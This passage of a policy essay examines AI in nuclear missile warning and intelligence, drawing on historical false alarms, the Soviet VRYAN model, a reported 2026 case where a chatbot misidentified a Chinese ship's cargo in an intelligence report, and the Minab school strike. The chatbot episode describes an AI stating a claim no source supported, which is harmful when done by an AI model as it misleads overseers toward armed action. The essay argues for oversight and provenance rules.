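Public evidence about AI in Russian and Chinese missile warning is very limited. Saltini and colleagues argue that China's newer system lets it adopt new technology quickly. Gebara (2026), an Air Force general responsible for nuclear policy, told Congress that China is shifting towards launch on warning, which would give it a strong reason to seek fast and accurate processing. But that isn't evidence that China has adopted AI, and Gebara may have emphasised the threat because he was asking Congress for money.

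Public discussion of Russia tends to return to Perimeter, the Soviet-era "Dead Hand", which former officials brought up in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*. Perimeter was built to send launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, so it offers little evidence of how Russia processes warning data today. This uncertainty is risky because, as Shanahan points out, just believing that a rival is handing nuclear functions to AI could be destabilising.

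### The case for AI in warning

The best argument for AI is that no staff could read and weigh all the data without it. The synthesis engine has to handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute in normal operation. As plain text, that would be at least 10,000 pages a minute, and in bursts the rate could be more than 150 times higher. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) quotes Cotton making the same point in 2024 about terabytes of data that would otherwise "hit the floor". The realistic alternatives to a learned filter are therefore a cruder filter or no one looking at the data at all.

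John Stengel of Northrop Grumman, which developed the false-track filter, told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Stengel was selling a product, but his reasoning is sound, since a sensor that can detect a dimmer missile will also detect dimmer fires and reflections. A model that uses dozens of features can remove many of these false tracks while missing fewer launches than a higher detection threshold would. Removing them also helps the crew, who would have less attention for a real track after a night of dismissing false ones.

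Agahi explains that AI can also find faults in the warning system by checking sensor readings for unusual patterns that point to broken equipment or unreliable data. For example, a model that has learned how a healthy radar behaves could flag one that reports a hundred missiles at once with no build-up, or one whose background noise has suddenly vanished. An officer looking at the finished display would see only the hundred missiles. Since technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, this may be the most valuable use of AI in warning. It is also less risky than filtering because it casts doubt on a warning without removing any data.

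Some former officials therefore reject a general ban. Chris McGuire, who worked on AI and nuclear policy at the White House, told ChinaTalk that the slogan "no AI in NC3" is "profoundly wrong" because AI will greatly benefit early warning and detection. McGuire would exclude AI from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms control official at the National Security Council, added that faster detection might give a president more time, but warned that AI could also introduce new ways to fail.

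This case is convincing for filtering and fault detection. Rockets fly often, and crews usually find out soon whether an event was real, so engineers have plenty of examples to train a model on and can see when it gets worse. The case is much weaker for judging whether a launch is an attack. No one has ever attacked the United States with nuclear missiles, so there are no real examples to train on. Agahi adds that the judgment depends on political and military context that an AI system may lack.

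Officers who favour AI in nuclear command acknowledge that its output is only as good as its data. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command, on the panel that TWZ covered, concluded that a human must stay in the loop to make sure the data are right. But a person who receives only the fused result can't check the data behind it. That requires access to the separate readings and enough familiarity with them to notice when one looks wrong.

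### Systems outside the nuclear chain

A rule that covered every step inside the nuclear warning system would still miss much of what shapes a leader's understanding of the situation. Shanahan argues that AI in ordinary intelligence tools, surveillance sensors and conventional weapons will influence nuclear decisions indirectly, possibly without the decision-makers knowing.

Suppose an image-recognition program in a conventional intelligence unit counts mobile missile launchers leaving their bases. It mistakes some fuel trucks for launchers and doubles the count. An analyst puts the figure into a daily summary, which may also include text from a chatbot. By evening, officers throughout the government believe the adversary is dispersing its nuclear forces. That night a satellite reports an ambiguous heat source. The NORAD commander, who weighs sensor data against intelligence, now finds an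 attack more plausible. An AI rule limited to nuclear systems wouldn't apply here, because none of the nuclear systems involved contain AI.

It is also hard to say where the nuclear system ends. Saltini and colleagues describe an "entanglement problem", in which most American nuclear command and control systems also support conventional missions. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 such systems, and Shanahan calls the number of other networks and sensors that feed or could feed them "staggering", adding that the boundary is even more blurred in some other nuclear states. NORAD's planned dashboards and the synthesis engine are hard to classify because their stated purposes are not nuclear, but their output could easily reach people who assess nuclear attacks.

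A rule covering every system could be unworkable, since almost any camera or database might one day influence a nuclear decision. Shanahan's proposals are more modest. Governments should map how AI in conventional systems could affect nuclear decisions, from the most likely effects to the most dangerous, and give the results to senior leaders. They should also require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

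A drafter could go further by attaching the rule to the information instead of the system. Any machine-made finding that enters an attack assessment would then carry a label stating how it was produced, regardless of whether it came from a warning satellite or an intelligence office. The rule would be weakest where people pass findings along. When an analyst summarizes a labeled image as "launchers are dispersing," the label is lost unless the analyst has a duty to include it.

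An oversight requirement would have to cover any software whose output enters the assessment of an attack, whether or not it is part of the nuclear system. It would have to identify each step where the software discards, merges or labels data, and mandate a record from which an officer can recover what was left out.

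## Four false missile alarms and how people recognised them

Officers have rejected false alarms before, often using evidence that their computers had not combined for them. Four cases are useful tests for any draft requirement: two American alarms, in 1979 and 1980, a Soviet one in 1983 and a Russian one in 1995. Declassified papers record the American alarms almost minute by minute. Accounts of the other two rely more on interviews and later reconstruction, so their details are less certain.

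### November 1979: a simulated attack on real screens

On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD's headquarters showed a mass Soviet missile attack, but the data came from a simulation. NORAD was still developing its new warning computers, and engineers tested them by running simulated attacks on the same machines that handled real warnings. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but hadn't received the money for one, according to the National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012).

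Many accounts, including PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, attribute the alarm to a training tape that someone loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive calls the "wrong tape" story a distortion, because nobody could explain how the simulation passed from the test software to the live display. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. They didn't know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

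The best evidence of what officers saw is a secret memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, which a White House aide submitted for the president to read (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). At NORAD the attack looked real at first. In less than a minute, though, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed things in their direct sensor feeds that a real attack could not have produced. NORAD's staff began to find contradictions about a minute into the alarm. Their display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on the way, but the radars that watch for them were working normally and had detected none. The warning satellites hadn't detected a launch either.

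Brown wrote that officers took less than six minutes to establish firmly that the alarm was false, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives the time as eight minutes. Either would be a large part of the flight time of a submarine-launched missile.

By then the system had automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Officers had convened a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that includes the president. Ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without the president on board.

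Accounts conflict over whether the nuclear forces went on higher alert. Brown assured Carter that none had. According to Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019), bomber and missile forces went on full alert. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. Brown wrote within two weeks of the event and could question the people involved, but he also had a reason to reassure the president. Perhaps missile crews received a preliminary warning without a formal change of alert, which would fit most of these details.

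NORAD then tightened its test procedures, but test data still passed as real twice in March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March the computer at a new radar site wrongly matched a simulated target to a real one, an error similar to matching a missile to a piece of debris. On 6 March a switch error at a satellite ground station in Australia let test data through. Staff recognised both errors at once. NORAD had put a general in charge of monitoring each test, and before the second it had also given everyone involved three days' notice and opened a telephone line between them. The officers knew where the data came from, so they did not have to judge whether the attack looked plausible.

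### June 1980: zeros that turned into twos

At about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, according to Hart and Goldwater. In less than two minutes, the SAC duty controller also ordered bomber and tanker crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

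*False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Defense Secretary Brown to Carter, gives the rest of the sequence. Six minutes after the first false display, SAC's screen began to show 2,020 missiles from a different radar network. Six minutes later, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 missiles, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed. NORAD's screen showed nothing throughout.

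The most likely cause was a faulty chip worth 46 cents. To check that its lines were open, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The device that prepared these messages, which contained the chip, replaced some of the zeros with twos at random. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so officers there could not see what the other posts were receiving. Brown later reported that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside that sentence.

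Within minutes, all the command posts concluded that the data were wrong. Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons: the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers didn't develop as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. The lack of detections was visible immediately, because the sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output. According to Brown, duty officers therefore knew from the beginning that the alarm was probably false.

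The alarm nevertheless lasted half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer convened a conference, then raised it to a threat assessment conference. Hart and Goldwater say this was done to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level triggers its own procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for takeoff. It took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that no attack was under way.

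Three days later, false missiles reappeared on the screens after NORAD had gone back to the configuration of 3 June in the hope of reproducing the fault. Programmers had installed a software check to catch such an error, but it failed to stop this one. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the displays, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

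Hart and Goldwater called SAC's reaction prudent, since bombers on the ground have only a few minutes to escape and starting an engine is easy to reverse. That is a fair defence of the order on 3 June, but a weaker defence of repeating it on 6 June, when NORAD was already looking for a known fault. On both days the officers had the evidence against the alarm in front of them, but their instructions required them to act on any indication of an attack. Raw data therefore doesn't help much if the procedure doesn't require people to look at it before acting.

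The Pentagon seems to have drawn the same conclusion. SAC's duty officer received new instructions to compare direct sensor data with NORAD's version under most conditions. A record published by the National Security Archive describes a broader order not to move forces in response to computer-generated threat data unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. The command centres also kept a voice line open so that people could override a false display, according to a fact sheet that Carter's national security adviser sent to the defense secretary (Brzezinski, 1980).

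The most famous story about these alarms also involves Brzezinski. As he told it to Robert Gates, later defense secretary, an aide telephoned at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from waking Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates linked the story to the simulation of November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980, which fits the hour of the alarm better. If the story is accurate, the false report nearly reached the president by telephone while the formal conferences were still one level below him.

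### September 1983: five missiles

According to Forden and colleagues, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a Soviet missile-warning bunker near Moscow soon after midnight on 26 September 1983. The Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. Petrov later recalled that the system rated the reliability of its alert as the highest possible. After a few minutes, he told his superiors that the alarm was false. Sunlight had caused it by reflecting off high clouds at an angle that the satellite's designers hadn't allowed for.

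Petrov's duty was to assess the warning and report it, and others would have decided whether to launch. The alarm was more believable because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO was preparing an exercise that practised the use of nuclear weapons there.

Petrov and later writers have emphasised different reasons for his decision. One was the small number of missiles, since Soviet officers had learned to expect an American attack with hundreds. Another was distrust of the satellites. The Soviet military had put the warning system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes Petrov as a software engineer who spent most working days fine-tuning the system and took regular shifts in the bunker to keep up with it. An ordinary duty officer might not have known how unreliable the system's highest rating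 was.

The third reason is that ground radar did not confirm the warning. Physics Today reports that the more reliable radars showed nothing unusual, but that they would have picked up the missiles only minutes later. An empty radar screen was therefore no evidence against an attack in the first minutes, because it would have been empty in a real one too. It became evidence once the missiles should have come into view. If Petrov reported before then, as seems likely, his decision depended mainly on his knowledge of the system and a guess about American strategy. He admitted that he was unsure.

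It is doubtful that the Soviet Union would have launched if Petrov had confirmed the warning, so his popular title, "the man who saved the world", may overstate what he did. The Soviet Union had built its forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, and officers above him could also have asked why the United States would start a war with five missiles. Petrov's report still removed a serious risk, though nobody knows how large it was.

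### January 1995: a real rocket

Shortly after dawn on 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large rocket climbing from the coast of Norway. It was a Black Brant XII, a research rocket carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier. The radars worked properly, but their crews never received the notice that would have explained what they were seeing.

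Early in its flight, the rocket resembled a missile fired from an American submarine. Petrov had doubted his alarm because it showed so few missiles, but that reasoning was less reassuring here, since Russian planners feared that an attack might begin with a single warhead exploding high above the country to blind its radars. The crews had to track the rocket for several minutes before they could tell that it was heading away from Russia, towards the Arctic. A missile from a submarine would have needed perhaps 15 minutes to reach its target.

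Russia's satellites could have helped only a little. They watched the missile fields in the United States, so seeing no launches there would have been evidence against a large attack but not against a single missile fired from the sea. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, concluded that the system could probably detect a massive attack but that nobody could rely on it to detect individual launches.

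Analysts disagree about how dangerous the alarm was. President Boris Yeltsin said it had led him to activate the mobile system through which a Russian president commands nuclear forces, according to Inter Press Service. If so, this alarm reached a head of state, unlike either American alarm. Forden and colleagues count it among the false alarms that nearly triggered a nuclear war, at a time when Russia's radar and satellite networks were breaking down. That description is probably too strong, because activating the system puts a president in touch with the commanders but doesn't order a launch. The radar data also soon showed that the alarm was false. Still, Yeltsin had to prepare for a decision using data from a single kind of sensor, and this happened only because someone hadn't passed on a letter.

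### If the officers had received only a verdict

Suppose that in each case one program had merged all the inputs and shown the officers a single line, such as "ballistic missile attack, confidence 0.95". The effect would have depended on where the error entered.

| Alarm | Where the error entered | Likely verdict on the screen | What the officers would have lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | The computers that processed the warning | Attack, with high confidence | Direct readings from satellites and radars |
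| 1980 | The outgoing message, after processing | Attack, although the program had found none | Direct readings, and the odd pattern of numbers |
| 1983 | One kind of sensor | Attack, with a confidence that depended on how the program treated empty radar screens | The small number of missiles, and the fact that only satellites had reported them |
| 1995 | The missing notice of the launch | Possible attack, until the rocket's path became clear | The path itself |

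The 1979 display was already a merged picture of this kind. Officers rejected it because they had another picture to compare it with. Knowing what an attack should look like would not have been enough, as the title of the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* makes clear. Engineers had designed the simulation to be realistic. If it had entered a modern fusion program as sensor data, the program would have found that the satellites and radars agreed perfectly and given the attack a very high score.

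In 1980, even a perfect fusion program would not have helped the officers at SAC, because the data was processed correctly and the error arose when the output was sent. An extra digit could have corrupted a confidence score as easily as a count of missiles. The officers could still have telephoned NORAD, but if their screen had shown only one line, they would have had no reason of their own to doubt the warning.

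The 1983 alarm is closest to the imagined case because Petrov received a verdict with a reliability rating. He could discount it because the display also showed the number of missiles and because he knew the software had faults. If a program had merged the satellite and radar data, its engineers would have had to decide how to interpret an empty radar screen in the first minutes. If they had counted it as evidence against an attack, the program would have given a low score to this false alarm and an equally low score to a real attack at the same stage.

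A month before the NORAD simulation, a false alarm in the United States showed that a statement of confidence can mislead. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom describes joining a conference call at four in the morning on 3 October. One of three West Coast radars had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom listened to NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system" and wondered how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but decided against it because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

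The radar had detected part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit. Another radar had made a similar report a few weeks earlier, also with high confidence, and Odom noted that the report was accurate because the radar was tracking a real object, a piece of space debris. High confidence that an object is there can be justified even when there are no good grounds for calling it an attack. If a program combines these two judgments into one score, an officer can't tell which of them the score supports.

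But merging would have helped in some ways. A program that received notices of planned launches along with radar data might have identified the Norwegian rocket in seconds. In 1979, software could have checked NORAD's display against the satellites and radars faster than the officers did, and flagged the contradiction. These benefits don't require hiding the separate readings. A display could show the program's conclusion next to what each sensor has and has not reported, and whether that sensor should have been able to detect anything yet.

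The knowledge that Petrov used is harder to preserve. He knew that the military had rushed the satellites into service, which no display would have shown him. Officers need to learn from the engineers how the system tends to fail, and relearn it when the software changes.

### Why the record looks so reassuring

A false alarm that led to nuclear war would probably have killed the officials involved and destroyed the records, so historians can study only false alarms that ended well. Four successes are also too few to show how often people fail. If officers mistook one false alarm in ten for a real attack, they would still judge four in a row correctly about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

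These four alarms are not a fair sample, partly because writers have paid most attention to dramatic cases. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false messages caused by faults in computers and communications equipment, and its spokesmen could only tell Hart and Goldwater that they might happen two or three times a year. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that American warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts. Much less is public about Soviet alarms.

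The circumstances of the American alarms also encouraged doubt. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, relatively low tension in November 1979 made officers sceptical from the start. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that a simultaneous Soviet missile test or a serious political crisis could have led them to launch bombers or do something worse. Petrov rejected an alarm at a tense time, but he was only one officer, and he had unusual expertise.

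These cases contain no real attack, so they can't show whether the same officers would have recognised one. Every reason for rejecting a false alarm could also lead someone to reject a true one. Someone using Petrov's test of numbers would dismiss a small attack, and an attack that began during an equipment fault might produce displays as confused as those of June 1980. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Brown was also determined not to let repeated false alarms cause people to ignore a real one.

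Better engineering could have prevented at least the two American alarms. Congress's auditor, the GAO, reached that conclusion in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), which blamed mistakes in procedure and too few software checks on outgoing messages. NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test facility. It changed the format of its line-check message so that a faulty digit could no longer look like a missile, and added codes that reveal whether a message has changed in transmission. It also gave its officers a display of what they were sending to the other command posts. Most of these measures required no human judgment during an alarm, and they probably did more good than asking officers to be more careful.

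But engineers can design checks only for failures they have thought of. The check they added after 3 June failed on 6 June, and GAO reported in 1985 that false events had not stopped. It also found that NORAD's computers processed data differently from those at other command posts. That could confuse officers in a crisis, but if every post used the same software, one error could produce the same false picture everywhere. The officers in 1979 did not need to know what had gone wrong with the computers, because they compared the display with sensor data that had reached them by another path. This method also works against faults nobody has foreseen.

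An oversight requirement would have to ensure that the officers who assess a warning receive each sensor's reading directly, not through the software that produces the verdict. It would also have to forbid them from moving nuclear forces in response to the verdict until they have compared it with those readings.

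## When the false picture comes from intelligence reports

The officers who rejected the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could compare the computer's output with what the satellites and radars had detected. Intelligence reports also affect whether an attack seems plausible, and they are harder to check. Radar cannot show whether a foreign government intends to strike or what is in a ship's hold. An officer who doubts such a report has to trace it to its sources, which is possible only if the report still identifies them.

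### VRYAN, the Soviet computer model

In the 1970s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, developed a computer model to warn Soviet leaders if the United States might be tempted to launch a surprise nuclear attack. The model was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". Much of what is public about it comes from *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released the review in 2015 with some passages blacked out.

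According to the Board, the model went into service in 1979 and had a database of 40,000 weighted elements. These reportedly represented the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, labour and currency reserves. The program turned all this into a single score for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Its experts considered 60 safe and 70 preferable, while a score below 40 would mean the Soviet Union was dangerously weak. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The Politburo, the country's top political body, reportedly received the results every month.

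The formula isn't public, but a simple version with invented numbers shows how much such a score can hide. Suppose that Soviet strength, relative to American strength, is 80 in military power, 20 in economic power and 55 in political influence, and that the programmers give these weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2:

score = 0.3 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.2 × 55 = 45

If the programmers give the economy a little more weight and the military a little less, changing the weights to 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the score drops to 39 and crosses the danger line, although nothing in the world has changed. A Politburo member who saw only the monthly score couldn't have distinguished this drop from one caused by a real American gain.

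The model, as the Board describes it, compared the two countries' strength, so even an accurate score would not have shown that an attack was coming. KGB analysts added the assumption that a decisively stronger United States might attack. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, seems to have doubted this. According to *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles 2020), he told the head of East Germany's secret police in July 1981 that the Americans wanted superiority so that they could "declare checkmate against us without starting a war".

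The KGB also ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of an attack. Such an order gives officers a reason to report anything that fits, and headquarters may then mistake their reports for independent confirmation of its fears. In a later history, the CIA (1997) found that the KGB had abandoned its usual caution in collecting these signs and had relied heavily on East German intelligence. The FBI noted that some American agencies had given double agents material that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack. This may have made matters worse, but nobody has shown that it affected VRYAN's score.

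Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The Board believed that some Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid, and suspected that a numerical model appealed to them because almost all had trained as engineers. One passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40, but censors blacked out the source of that claim. The Board found no military plans tied to the model and couldn't establish how much it influenced the Politburo.

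Miles, who used archives from across the former Soviet alliance, is far more sceptical. Miles says the project was "nowhere near operational" in November 1983, when NATO held Able Archer 83, the nuclear exercise that many accounts describe as a near-disaster. Miles names several other historians who reject that description, including Mark Kramer, Raymond Garthoff and Vojtech Mastny.

Miles had Eastern records that the Board lacked and is probably the better guide to 1983. The two accounts may also partly concern different things, since the Board described a computer model inside the KGB and Miles wrote about the whole effort to detect an attack. So VRYAN is good evidence of how a warning can hide its assumptions, but weak evidence that a computer nearly started a war.

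American analysts also made confident judgments, without any such model. In two 1984 estimates, they wrote that they believed "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. If Miles is right, they may have been closer to the truth than the Board thought. But the Board's complaint about their certainty is still valid, because the United States knew very little then about how the Kremlin made decisions. A president couldn't have told from the tone of the estimates how little was known.

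The Board recommended that the most important estimates set out each major explanation, how likely it is, and how much harm would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose analysts see an 80 percent chance that Soviet talk of war is propaganda and a 20 percent chance that the fear is real. Dismissing a real fear might cause 100 units of harm, and taking propaganda seriously might cause 5. The expected harm is then 20 (0.2 × 100) for dismissing the fear and 4 (0.8 × 5) for taking it seriously. A president should therefore act cautiously even though the fear is probably not real, but a report that gave only the judgment "probably propaganda" would encourage the president to dismiss it.

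### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the US war with Iran, an American intelligence report contained a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, based on four unnamed sources.

An analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to write up the result as a standard intelligence report, a format military officials trust, and sent it out.

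The military made plans to intercept the ship. Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two said that aircraft were already in the air. Just before the operation was due to start, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that AI had helped to produce it, and found the mistake.

CNN could not learn what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though a former official said the government's tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. It is also unclear what the analyst asked, whether the false identification had any basis in the sources, and why officials took a second look. The reason for the second look matters most to anyone drafting a rule, because other units could adopt a procedure that required it, but the military may just have been lucky that someone was suspicious.

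One source said the report had "almost started a war". That may be an exaggeration, since a boarding could have ended with only an angry protest from Beijing, but it would have been an armed confrontation with a nuclear-armed state over cargo that wasn't there. The officials who stopped the boarding had time to investigate because a ship moves slowly. Nobody would have time to investigate a similar report that reached a warning centre a few minutes before a missile was due to land.

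The mixture of sources probably made the report more convincing. Readers who know that a report draws on secret intercepts may assume its main claim comes from them. But a chatbot produces text that plausibly fits its input, and can state something that no source contained, an error known as a hallucination. One of CNN's sources said there had been other such cases in the intelligence agencies. Lillis and Cohen also found that the government has no common standard for verifying what these tools produce.

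### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. US military records listed the building as an Iranian naval facility. The US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility by September, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), although American investigators had long thought US forces were probably responsible.

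Casualty figures vary, partly because some count only children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, reports at least 123 children killed and estimates of 150 to 175 deaths in total. Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026) gives Iranian state television's figure of 168 dead.

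In 2019, years before the war, an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, according to Los Angeles Times reporting summarised by The Decoder. The tool had no link to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, relying on satellite images that were seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

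AI's contribution is much less clear. The military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which analyses satellite, drone, radar and intelligence data to identify potential targets. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's AI model, Claude, was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. That doesn't establish that Claude suggested the school, or that anyone relied on its output for this strike. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web.

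Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). But Bloomberg's sources said an unreleased Pentagon review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline goes further than that list and has the Pentagon simply blaming AI. Palantir and the investigators could both be right, because software can work as designed on an outdated record and commanders can still be wrong to rely on the result. Former officials similarly told O'Connor, in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), that the systems mostly did what their makers had programmed them to do, and that the people using them may not have been able to keep up.

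The Pentagon has not publicly settled the question. It began an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress had demanded the findings. The Pentagon still had not released them in late November.

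*Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) reports that Palantir, the military's supplier, nevertheless upgraded Maven to review the underlying intelligence again before recommending a target. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, tightened its procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. The value of a second review depends on which sources the software can search. If it only re-examines the same seven-year-old images, it will probably find the same naval facility, but it might find the analyst's note if it can also search other databases.

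### How a finished report loses its history

In each case the final recipient got something that looked complete: a monthly score, a standard intelligence report or an entry in a target database. These formats are useful because a commander can't read every intercept, and a familiar layout makes important facts easy to find. But the layout is the same whether an analyst spent a week on the sources or a chatbot spent a few seconds.

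Suppose a ship's manifest lists a metal alloy that has many industrial uses. One analyst writes that the alloy "could be used in centrifuges", the machines that enrich uranium. A second analyst shortens this to "possible centrifuge material", and a briefing officer changes that to "nuclear components". Nobody has lied, and each change saves the next reader time. But the rewriting has removed the claim's provenance, so the commander can no longer see that it rests only on one line of a cargo list and a guess about the alloy's purpose. Software that merges sensor data can lose provenance too, but a sensor reading at least starts as a measurement, with a time and place of origin.

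Readers also tend to assume that someone before them has checked the claim. Suppose three people must approve a report before a commander acts on it, and each would catch a false report half the time if they checked the original sources. If all three check, about one false report in eight gets through (0.5³ = 0.125). If each checks only one time in ten, each catches 5 percent of false reports, and about six in seven reach the commander with the same three approvals (0.95³ ≈ 0.86).

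True information can also fail to reach the people who need it. The analyst's note about the school was correct, but it sat in a system that the people choosing targets didn't consult. Similarly, in the early 1980s the FBI noticed that Czechoslovak spies were suddenly trying hard to find signs of an American attack. This was evidence that the Soviet alliance was worried, but the Board found that it never reached the analysts who were assessing whether the fear was real. A rule that only made reports show their sources would therefore not be enough. It would also have to require the people preparing a report to search for evidence against it, including in systems they don't normally use.

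### Bad intelligence is older than AI

Some of this evidence supports the view that AI is not the real problem. Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." She said such officers don't mention how uncertain their information is or even ask where it came from. People wrote the overconfident estimates of 1984 and failed to update the record of the school. Some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Shanahan, the former head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, whatever software it uses.

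AI might even have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts want software to compare the military's records with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. Such a tool could have flagged the school in seconds. It would have been less useful for the Chinese ship, since public maps don't show a ship's cargo.

But Schneider added that AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see where the data came from. In the past, an experienced reader could often recognize a careless analyst's report by its missing dates or vague sourcing. A chatbot can hide those signs by putting the same weak evidence into flawless official prose. Asking the chatbot how it reached its conclusion doesn't solve the problem, because its explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. People also tend to rely on a machine's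 output more than its accuracy warrants, which is known as automation bias.

The pace has changed too. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, an average of one every 86 seconds. That isn't how long anyone spent on each target, because many people worked in parallel and much of the planning came earlier. But at that rate, a command would probably need many people to trace every target back to its sources. Several of CNN's sources said AI has also put analysts under pressure to publish faster.

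There is little evidence that AI has made targeting more accurate. In *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after the military introduced AI, though that alone doesn't show that AI caused the increase.

The reply is therefore right about where many errors begin, but that is a better reason to extend the rules to human work than to leave AI out of them. A label saying "AI helped to write this" might have prompted an earlier check of the report on the Chinese ship, but it would not have helped with the outdated entry for the school, which people had created and reviewed.

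An oversight rule would have to require every intelligence claim in an attack assessment to come with its original source, its date and the name of whoever last checked it against that source, whether a person or a program wrote the report. Officers would have to treat any claim without this record as unconfirmed, and someone would have to search for contrary evidence before the claim could support a decision to use force.

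## How much two agreeing sensors prove

Agreement between two reports is strong evidence if their sources go wrong for different reasons, but it proves almost nothing if the same fault can make both wrong. The rule in the American warning system is therefore to look for confirmation from two different kinds of sensor. Software that merges the sensors' data can remove most of the benefit even if the rule stays the same.

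### Heat and echoes

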